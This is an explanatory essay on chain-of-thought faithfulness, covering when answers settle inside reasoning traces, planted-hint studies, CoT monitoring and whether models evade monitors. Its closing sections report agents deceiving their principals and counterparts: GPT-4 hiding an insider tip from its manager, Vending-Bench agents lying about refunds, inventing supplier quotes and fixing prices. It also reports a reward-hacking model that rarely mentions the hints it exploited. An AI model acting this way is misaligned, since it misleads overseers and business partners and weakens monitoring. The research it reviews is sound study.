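Most of the agents in the hidden-information games had to name a move immediately. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it bids, and its choice can settle at any point in that text. Anything it writes after that point cannot have helped form the choice, even if it sounds sensible.

Several studies examine when a model's decision forms within its written reasoning. They use moves in a grid game, exam questions, logic puzzles and sums rather than market decisions, so applying their findings to bids and prices is an extrapolation.

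### Stopping the model partway

Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model held the key. The model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The median reasoning trace was 1,480 tokens long.

The researchers measured which move was most probable at different points in the model's reasoning. They cut each trace at up to 80 points, usually about 20 tokens apart. After each cut, they added a fixed piece of text that made the model answer immediately, and they recorded the probability it gave to each move. For example, if a cut after 200 tokens gives right 40%, up 35%, left 15% and down 10%, right is the most probable move at that point. Each forced answer is a separate run, so it does not affect the original decision.

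Over 1,276 decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. At the final cut, the preferred move always matched the actual one.

The commitment point is the earliest cut in the reasoning trace after which the preferred move never changes. Its median position was 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also found a sentence in which the model stated its choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

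### How firm the commitment is

A commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, and it may mark a weak preference. A model that slightly favours right at every cut counts as committed from the start. This seems to explain some of the early commitments. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, the model gave that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The average was 0.14 for decisions that ended in up or down. Decisions to go right also had the earliest commitment points, at a median of 39% of the trace. Under a stricter standard, which requires the probability of the eventual move to rise above 0.8 and stay there, the median is 65%.

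The 523-token lead also depends on how the announcement was defined. It had to be a concluding sentence that named the eventual move and was not followed by a sentence mentioning a different one. A model that wrote "go right" and then mentioned going up on the next turn might not yet count as having announced its move, though most readers would think it had.

The models' preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point. The chance of a change at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last, which Okcu and colleagues describe as a gradual process. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the model would later prefer another move, at least for a while.

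It is also doubtful that the model usually decided before writing about any moves. Only 37% of decisions reached their commitment point before the first mention of a possible move. The probability of the eventual move did rise in almost the same way at cuts before that mention, but the late cuts in this comparison come from unusual traces in which the model named no move until near the end.

The model's writing changed around the commitment point. Before it, 68% of sentences restated the grid and 25% worked on a solution. Afterwards, 29% restated the grid and 45% worked on a solution. A good deal of the working that a reader would take for the model's reasons therefore came after its preference had settled. The labels came from gpt-oss-20b itself, and the researchers found that about a fifth of the sentences it labelled as solving were something else.

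The model rarely corrected a fact when it changed its preferred move. In a smaller sample, the researchers asked the model at each sentence about the key, the door and the walls around it. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. The model went from a poor move to an optimal one 182 times and from optimal to poor 161 times. It may have been correcting or introducing mistakes about the route, which the questions did not cover. In three other cases, though, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a move and made the move anyway.

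The "belief-action gap" in the paper's title compares the model's move with the best one available by its own estimates. Okcu and colleagues used a probe to estimate where the model placed itself on the grid, and they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is

R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

In a constructed example, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model answered straight from the prompt and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probe identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% after it. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the match between estimates and moves without making the estimates more precise. This result is uncertain, however, because the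 inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from.

### Moving reasoning from one decision to another

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning influenced the choice by combining the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. For our bidder, this would be like keeping a prompt about a rival that stops bidding around 40 and inserting reasoning about a rival that stops around 30.

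The model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning. Across 396 mismatched pairs, it gave the move matching the reasoning an average probability of 0.598–0.673, depending on how much text the researchers had transferred, and the move matching the prompt 0.129–0.165. Even the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to make the model favor the move matching it. Since early reasoning mostly restates the grid, the model was probably acting on a written description of the wrong situation, even though the right one was still in its prompt.

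The researchers also tried adding a single sentence, which claimed that the model's second choice was the correct move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A sentence that names a move can overturn even a strong preference, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the sentence naming a move came just before the model had to answer, so the model had no chance to check the grid again. Macar and colleagues let models continue reasoning after an insertion and found that borrowed sentences often had little effect.

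Changing the network's activations affected the decision much less than changing the text did. The researchers could use the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens to predict fairly well how decided the model was. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. Replacing all of them at one layer with activations from another trace worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

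Okcu and colleagues conclude only that these particular edits did not control the move reliably. The edits covered 12 tokens, and the model still had access to the rest of its reasoning. The result does not show that the decision depends on the words rather than the activations, since words can affect the model only through activations.

### Early answers to exam questions

Larger models can settle on an answer even earlier when a question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice exams. It tried to predict each model's final answer with a probe, with forced answers, and with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

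On the easier exam, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor was. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the model's answer did not change.

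On a harder, graduate-level science exam, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe and the monitor improved at noticeably different rates even on the harder questions.

Boppana and colleagues also counted how often a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The counts show a weaker pattern than the claim in their abstract that these moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows a large shift. On the easier exam, DeepSeek-R1 had 0.045 such moments per step in ordinary traces and 0.020 in traces where the probe was confident throughout. A "wait, let me check" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but models also write it when their answer is already settled.

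Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after 13–23% for Google's Gemma 4.

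Scalena and colleagues found a sharp change where Okcu and colleagues found a gradual one, even though both teams studied gpt-oss-20b. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. With four possible moves, the model always has some favourite, but it can't favour the answer to a difficult maths problem before working it out. Scalena and colleagues also left out every problem the model could solve without reasoning and kept only those in which reasoning had greatly raised its confidence, so that rise had to happen somewhere in each trace.

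gpt-oss-20b changed its answers to competition maths problems more often when numbers in its reasoning were altered before the boundary than after it. When 20% of the numbers before the boundary were altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when 20% of those after it were altered. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

Altering half the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text had some influence, although Scalena and colleagues conclude that it has little to none. Their comparison with the earlier text is also uneven. When they altered the later numbers, the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct version to use.

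They acknowledge that forcing an answer may push a model to commit to something it would have kept questioning. They also did not test agents, and they warn that a commitment boundary may take a different form in agents or not exist.

### Whether later steps lose their influence

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of individual steps in three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put an error into one step, deleted all the steps after it, and measured the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. The loss is

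loss = (preference with the original steps − preference with the error) / |preference with the original steps| × 100

If the preference falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the change.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and say that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their own table gives a wider range:

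| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

For two of the three models, the most influential step in the logic task was the last one, so there were no later steps in which influence could decline. These traces were short calculations with no rechecking, which may be why influence peaked so late. A reasoning model that rechecks its answer several times writes much more text after first reaching it.

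The losses from these deletions are also hard to interpret. A small loss could mean that a step did not matter or, as Ye and colleagues point out, that the earlier steps were already enough. Gemma's average loss on the logic task was −52.5%, although it answered 99% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning was a rationalisation. Gemma may instead have reached the answer early, and its confidence may have fallen as the text went on, which would mean that the text did influence it for the worse.

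### Sentences before and after the choice

Suppose an experimenter stops our bidder after each sentence of a longer trace and forces a bid 30 times. The figures are invented.

| Last sentence written | Mean forced bid |
|---|---|
| None | 46.1 |
| "This rival stopped at 38, 41 and 40." | 42.2 |
| "A bid of 42 would leave a profit of 8." | 41.9 |
| "I have 60 left, so I can afford it." | 42.0 |

The bid settles after the sentence about the rival. The sentences about profit and the budget came later, so they can't have produced the original preference for 42, but they may still have mattered. If the bidder had miscopied its budget as "I have 30 left", it might have lowered its bid, just as the model in the grid changed its move after a single sentence. A late sentence can be a check that the decision happens to pass. It can also accurately report something that influenced the bid earlier, because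 the budget was in the prompt from the beginning.

The sentence about the rival came at the right point to have caused the change, but to show that it did, the experimenter would have to replace that sentence and force the bid again.

How early a bidder settles on a bid probably depends on how hard the decision is. A routine bid against a familiar rival may be like a recall question, where the model chooses before it writes the first word of its reasoning. The bid menus that Khaleti and colleagues used are more like the difficult exam, because the models they tested did little better than chance without written reasoning.

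### How a model adds 36 and 59

Forced answers show when a choice settles but not how the network arrived at it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to follow the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

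When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel routes. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to favour an answer ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a valid method but not the one it used.

The feature for 6 and 9 also works when the text contains no written sum. It was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so the feature affects the model's output.

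Other models also add by methods that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire, an AI research company, describes a circuit that adds 6 and 8 by computing several remainders of the sum in parallel, such as those after division by 2, 5 and 10.

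In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt suggests an answer to a problem, and the model works backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that leads to it. The model writes this step before its answer, even though the suggested answer shaped it. Similarly, if our bidder's owner mentioned that 42 sounded about right, the bidder might write that its rival will probably stop at 41. A reader who looked only at the order of the sentences would think the bid was based on that estimate.

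The model can also choose a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features changed the rhyme. The researchers found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

An explanation written after a choice can still correctly name something that produced it. In one medical example, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word had not appeared in the prompt, but features for it were active when the model chose. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model asked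 about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what happens inside the model. The cases therefore show that a model can describe its process correctly or incorrectly, but not how often it does either.

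### What a model can put into words

One reason the model gives a false account of its addition may be that it has no access to the routes it used. A July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with, and much more processing that it cannot report or reason with.

The researchers found this set with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the probability of each word, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts shows which words a pattern of activations generally makes the model more likely to say. The lens can then produce a ranked list of words for a single moment, including words the model may never write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to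 five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

With these representations suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If a bidding agent works the same way, it might be able to report an estimate it had deliberately reasoned with, such as where its rival will stop bidding, but not a habit that automatically raises its bids. The lens would be an imperfect way to check this because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

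A training experiment in the same paper suggests that what a model is disposed to say can affect what it does. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Suppressing the representations the training had added mostly reversed the improvement. A similar experiment could train a bidder to say, when interrupted, that it was saving money for later sales, then test whether it bid less when left alone.

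## Influences that the explanation leaves out

Suppose our bidder's owner remarks that 42 sounds about right, and the remark moves the bid from 45 to 42. A full explanation of the bid would mention the remark. Researchers create such situations by adding a hint to a question. They confirm that the model's answer changes to the one the hint suggests, then check whether its explanation mentions the hint. This reverses the order of most counterfactual tests, which start with a fact the model cites and check whether it affected the decision.

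### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The survey by Wang and colleagues reprints one of the paper's questions, which asks whether the sentence "LeBron James took a corner kick" is plausible. James plays basketball and corner kicks are part of football, so the right answer is B, "implausible". In one version, the user adds, "I think the answer is A but I'm curious to hear what you think." In another, the prompt begins with solved examples whose options the researchers have reordered so that the right answer is always A.

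Models often changed their answers in response to such cues but typically did not mention the cues in their written reasoning. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that this result is evidence against a simple causal chain from question to reasoning to answer. The result does not show that the cue bypassed the reasoning, because a cue can change which arguments a model writes down without appearing in any of them.

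Turpin and colleagues measured the effect by how far accuracy fell. Later studies check, for each answer that changed, whether the model acknowledges the cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

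Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened in 20.2% to 44.6% of hinted runs, depending on the model.

These runs produced the 10,276 reasoning traces that Young also used to compare scoring methods. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate. The table gives the results for each hint, both under Sonnet and under the method that searches for set phrases and then uses a panel of models to judge the rest.

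| Hint | What the prompt claims | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | The question's data tags list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
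| Unethical information | Someone found this option in the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text, and it changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

The last column casts doubt on Young's suggestion that models find it harder to acknowledge deference to an expert or to their own past answers than to report that someone has broken a rule. Nearly every trace that followed the professor contained a phrase about the professor or satisfied the panel, and Sonnet often judged that the trace had not relied on the professor's opinion. So the models rarely hid the opinion, and more often wrote as if it had not affected them.

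### Why the rates differ so much

At least three studies have measured how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges that a cue influenced its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 39%, and Young 74.8%. Young attributes the gap between the last two to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The measured rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as much as on the model.

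A trace that leaves out the hint may be accurate, because something else may have changed the model's answer. Young ran each version of a question only once, and even an irrelevant change to a prompt can change an answer. A model that switched for some other reason would still choose the hinted option about a third of the time, because three options remain. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question four more times without the added information.

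Most of these hints are also misleading or improper, unlike the facts in a bidding prompt. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Perhaps the model comments on hints that conflict with the rest of the problem and silently uses those that fit. If so, our bidder might rely on an accurate record of its rival without mentioning it. But a bidding prompt presents the budget and the rival's record as the obvious things to discuss, so an agent has more reason to mention them than a model has to mention an incidental hint in a logic puzzle.

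### Facts that arrive through a tool

Market agents get many of their facts from tools. The merchants in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, for example, used tools to look up their costs and notes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether getting facts this way affects what models acknowledge. Its 15 open models include DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, all much newer than the models in Young's experiment.

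Each prompt concerned a contested matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some prompts summarized the user's views, while others included raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. When an answer matched the user's leanings, a second model checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to them, rather than just mentioning the user's views.

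All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often for raw material than for summaries. Clarity does not seem to explain this gap, which remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw material that models had rated about equally clear.

Our bidder's rival history is also raw data. It lists the figures 38, 41 and 40 without a summary that the rival usually stops around 40. This evidence suggests that an agent would be less likely to write that it was responding to the rival if it had to work out the rival's habits from a log.

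The comparison has a problem, however, because some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence. Across the four conditions, 43–58% of the answers that Gema and colleagues scored took the user's side. The same scenarios appeared with opposite leanings, so a model that ignored the user but always took a side would agree with the user half the time. The researchers kept only cases where the model had not taken a side without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but still possible. The lowest rate, 43%, came from raw material in tool results. Models may have written least about the cue in this condition partly because it influenced them least.

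Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to say how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. They measured how often an answer followed the user's leanings without a stated decision to do so. The gap in this rate between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common in response to user messages.

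They also measured how much the trace helps a reader detect tailoring. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored transcripts from eight of the models for signs of tailoring. With the trace, it scored a tailored transcript higher than an untailored one 71–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Compared with seeing only the prompt and answer, this was an improvement of just 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and there was no detectable improvement when the cue came from a tool.

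### Tasks that need written steps

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responds to the early hint experiments. METR accepts that nobody can take everything in a trace at face value, but argues that a trace can still contain enough information to monitor a model in practice. It compares the trace to a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring planning or a long sequence of steps. A scratchpad need not list every influence on an answer, but it should contain the intermediate results that the model needs.

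Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a related argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues summarise it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). By their account, the earlier failures all involved answers that the models could reach without writing anything. For example, a model can choose the option that a professor recommends just by copying a letter, and the reasoning it then writes may rationalise an answer it already has. If a model needs written steps to reach an answer, those steps should show how it got there.

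The argument depends on whether the model can use a hint without writing out its reasoning, however hard the question would be without the hint. Copying a letter from a hint is just as easy when the question is about quantum physics. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues, among others, found more unfaithful traces on difficult questions than on easy ones. This seems to contradict the argument, but the hint removes the difficulty of those questions.

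*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against scoring an explanation as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint, because this assumes that a model's internal computation translates cleanly into a step-by-step narrative. This is a good reason not to expect a trace to describe how a network adds two numbers. The argument is less persuasive when a trace omits a professor's opinion that reversed the answer, because the model could have reported that influence in one sentence.

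Bürger and colleagues tested the argument about necessary steps on benign tasks that models find hard. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions based on facts such as a patient's age, sex and laboratory results. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis when it answered immediately. In these cases, the model could not have reached the diagnosis first and then written reasons for it.

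They deleted one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 responses to each version. From the results, they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the right answer with the fact in the prompt, and p₀ is the probability without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our bidder bids 42 in 50% of runs when it can see its rival's record and in 40% when it cannot. Then R is (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50, or 20%. The record influenced at least a fifth of the bids of 42, provided that including it in the prompt does not make 42 more likely for other reasons. If only 5% of the explanations for those bids cite the record as an influence, they omit it too often, even though nobody can tell which individual bids it influenced.

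In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. A field labelled "query on thyroxine", which concerns a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact as a reason. Models often copied out all the patient's details at the start, but the judge counted a fact only if the reasoning later used it. The traces from a second medical task also often omitted the influence of sex and age.

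A further experiment tested whether these facts had bypassed the written reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off once the model's preferred answer had settled, and supplied the fact only when the model gave its answer. The patient's sex then had about 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have occurred while the model was writing its reasoning. For example, the patient's sex may have changed which conditions the model considered or how it weighed a laboratory result.

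Unlike a rationalisation, this reasoning did affect the diagnosis, as someone could confirm by editing the reasoning. But a reader would not learn from it that the patient's sex had also shaped the diagnosis.

The influences were fairly small, and it is debatable whether a useful explanation should mention all of them. Bürger and colleagues counted a fact only if removing it lowered the chance of a right answer by more than 8 percentage points in more than five cases of the same condition. This test rules out most accidents of wording, but a fact can pass it by changing the outcome of many close decisions. The experiments cover only four models, each with at most 31 billion parameters.

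The results limit the scope of the reply from Emmons and colleagues but don't overturn it. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that the earlier experiment required the model to spend many consecutive steps on what the reader was looking for. They expect such influences to appear in the trace if the model needs enough steps to process them. The model doesn't need those steps to process a patient's sex, even when it needs them to reach the diagnosis.

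### Budgets and long records

Our bidder can compare 42 with 60 without writing anything, so it may check its budget before every bid without mentioning the check. An owner who finds nothing about money in the trace has learned very little about whether money affects the agent's bids, and would have to edit the budget to find out.

Saving for later sales takes more work. An agent with 60 left to spend and five more items to come has to estimate what each will cost, decide which are worth having and work out how much it can spend now. If a model cannot do this without writing out the steps, and none of them appear in its trace, the agent is probably not planning its spending this way.

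Rival histories differ in the same way. Three figures near 40 are easy to summarise, and a model could well respond to them without mentioning them. Suppose instead that the record covers 60 sales and that the rival stops at 40 after a win but at 48 after a loss. To use this pattern, the agent has to sort the sales into two groups, compare them and check what happened last time. A model that cannot do this internally has to write out at least some of the steps, which a reader can check against the record.

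An experimenter can test whether the agent needs to write out its reasoning to use the pattern by asking for one bid immediately and another after reasoning. Suppose the rival won the last sale, and wins and losses are equally common in the record. An agent that uses only the overall average of 44 might bid 45, while one that has found the pattern might bid 41. If the agent bids 41 only after reasoning, the writing probably matters. If it bids 41 immediately, it can use the pattern without writing, so a trace that omits the pattern doesn't show that the agent missed it.

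With the bid menus that Khaleti and colleagues used, the models had to write out their calculations to bid well, but several still had an unexplained lean towards the highest bid. Some influences on a result can go unstated even when the task requires written steps, as with the patient's sex.

Models also differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. On most tasks, Lanham and colleagues' larger model relied on its written reasoning less than the smaller one did, so a newer bidder may detect a pattern without writing out the steps its predecessor needed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that reasoning traces from GPT-6 Astra were substantially less informative for monitoring than those of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

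### Reasons written for someone else

An owner may see the final answer but not the trace. Young searched the traces and final answers for words associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "grader". The words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A simpler explanation for this than suppression, Young's term, is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a letter with a short comment has little room to mention influences. The comparison shows that an owner who reads only the final answer misses a great deal. To show that the model was misleading anyone, the researcher would have to ask it for its reasons and get a false reply.

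In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a share trader in a simulated company. GPT-4 received a confidential tip about a profitable trade and had been told that the company's management disapproved of trading on such information. It made the trade, then hid the tip in its report to its manager and gave another reason.

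The manager's disapproval gave the agent a reason to leave out the tip, which makes this case different from that of a model that fails to mention a patient's sex. The agent could know exactly why it bought the shares and still tell the manager something else, so a better account of its reasoning would not necessarily make its report more honest. An owner could test the reported reason by removing the tip and seeing whether the agent still made the trade.

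GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer agents have also given false accounts of their business dealings. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In another version, several agents run competing machines.

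Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports that three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) used deceptive practices such as lying about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 did not, although it still fixed prices with rivals, less often than the earlier models. In June, however, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such offer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 later invented supplier bids too, while reaching a record average balance of $11,182.

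The agent gave the invented quote as its reason for wanting a lower price, and the simulation's records can show that this reason was false. But a false reason given in a negotiation is weak evidence about whether the agent's private reasoning is accurate. Fable 5 wrote openly about another plan in its private text, saying it saw a chance to profit while "locking [a competitor] into a dependent relationship". An owner who read only the agent's messages to suppliers and rivals would understand its aims less well than one who also read its private text.

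Other false statements may not be deliberate. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The agent may have been lying, or its prompt may no longer have contained a record of what it had done, because a run lasts for many millions of tokens and the agents periodically compress their history to make room. To tell which, one would have to check what the agent could still read when it denied it.

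Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The model may have planned to undercut them from the start, or it may have meant to keep to the minimum and changed its mind when sales fell. Its later prices are consistent with both explanations. Its reasoning from when it proposed the minimum would be better evidence, particularly if it had already worked out what it would earn by undercutting the others.
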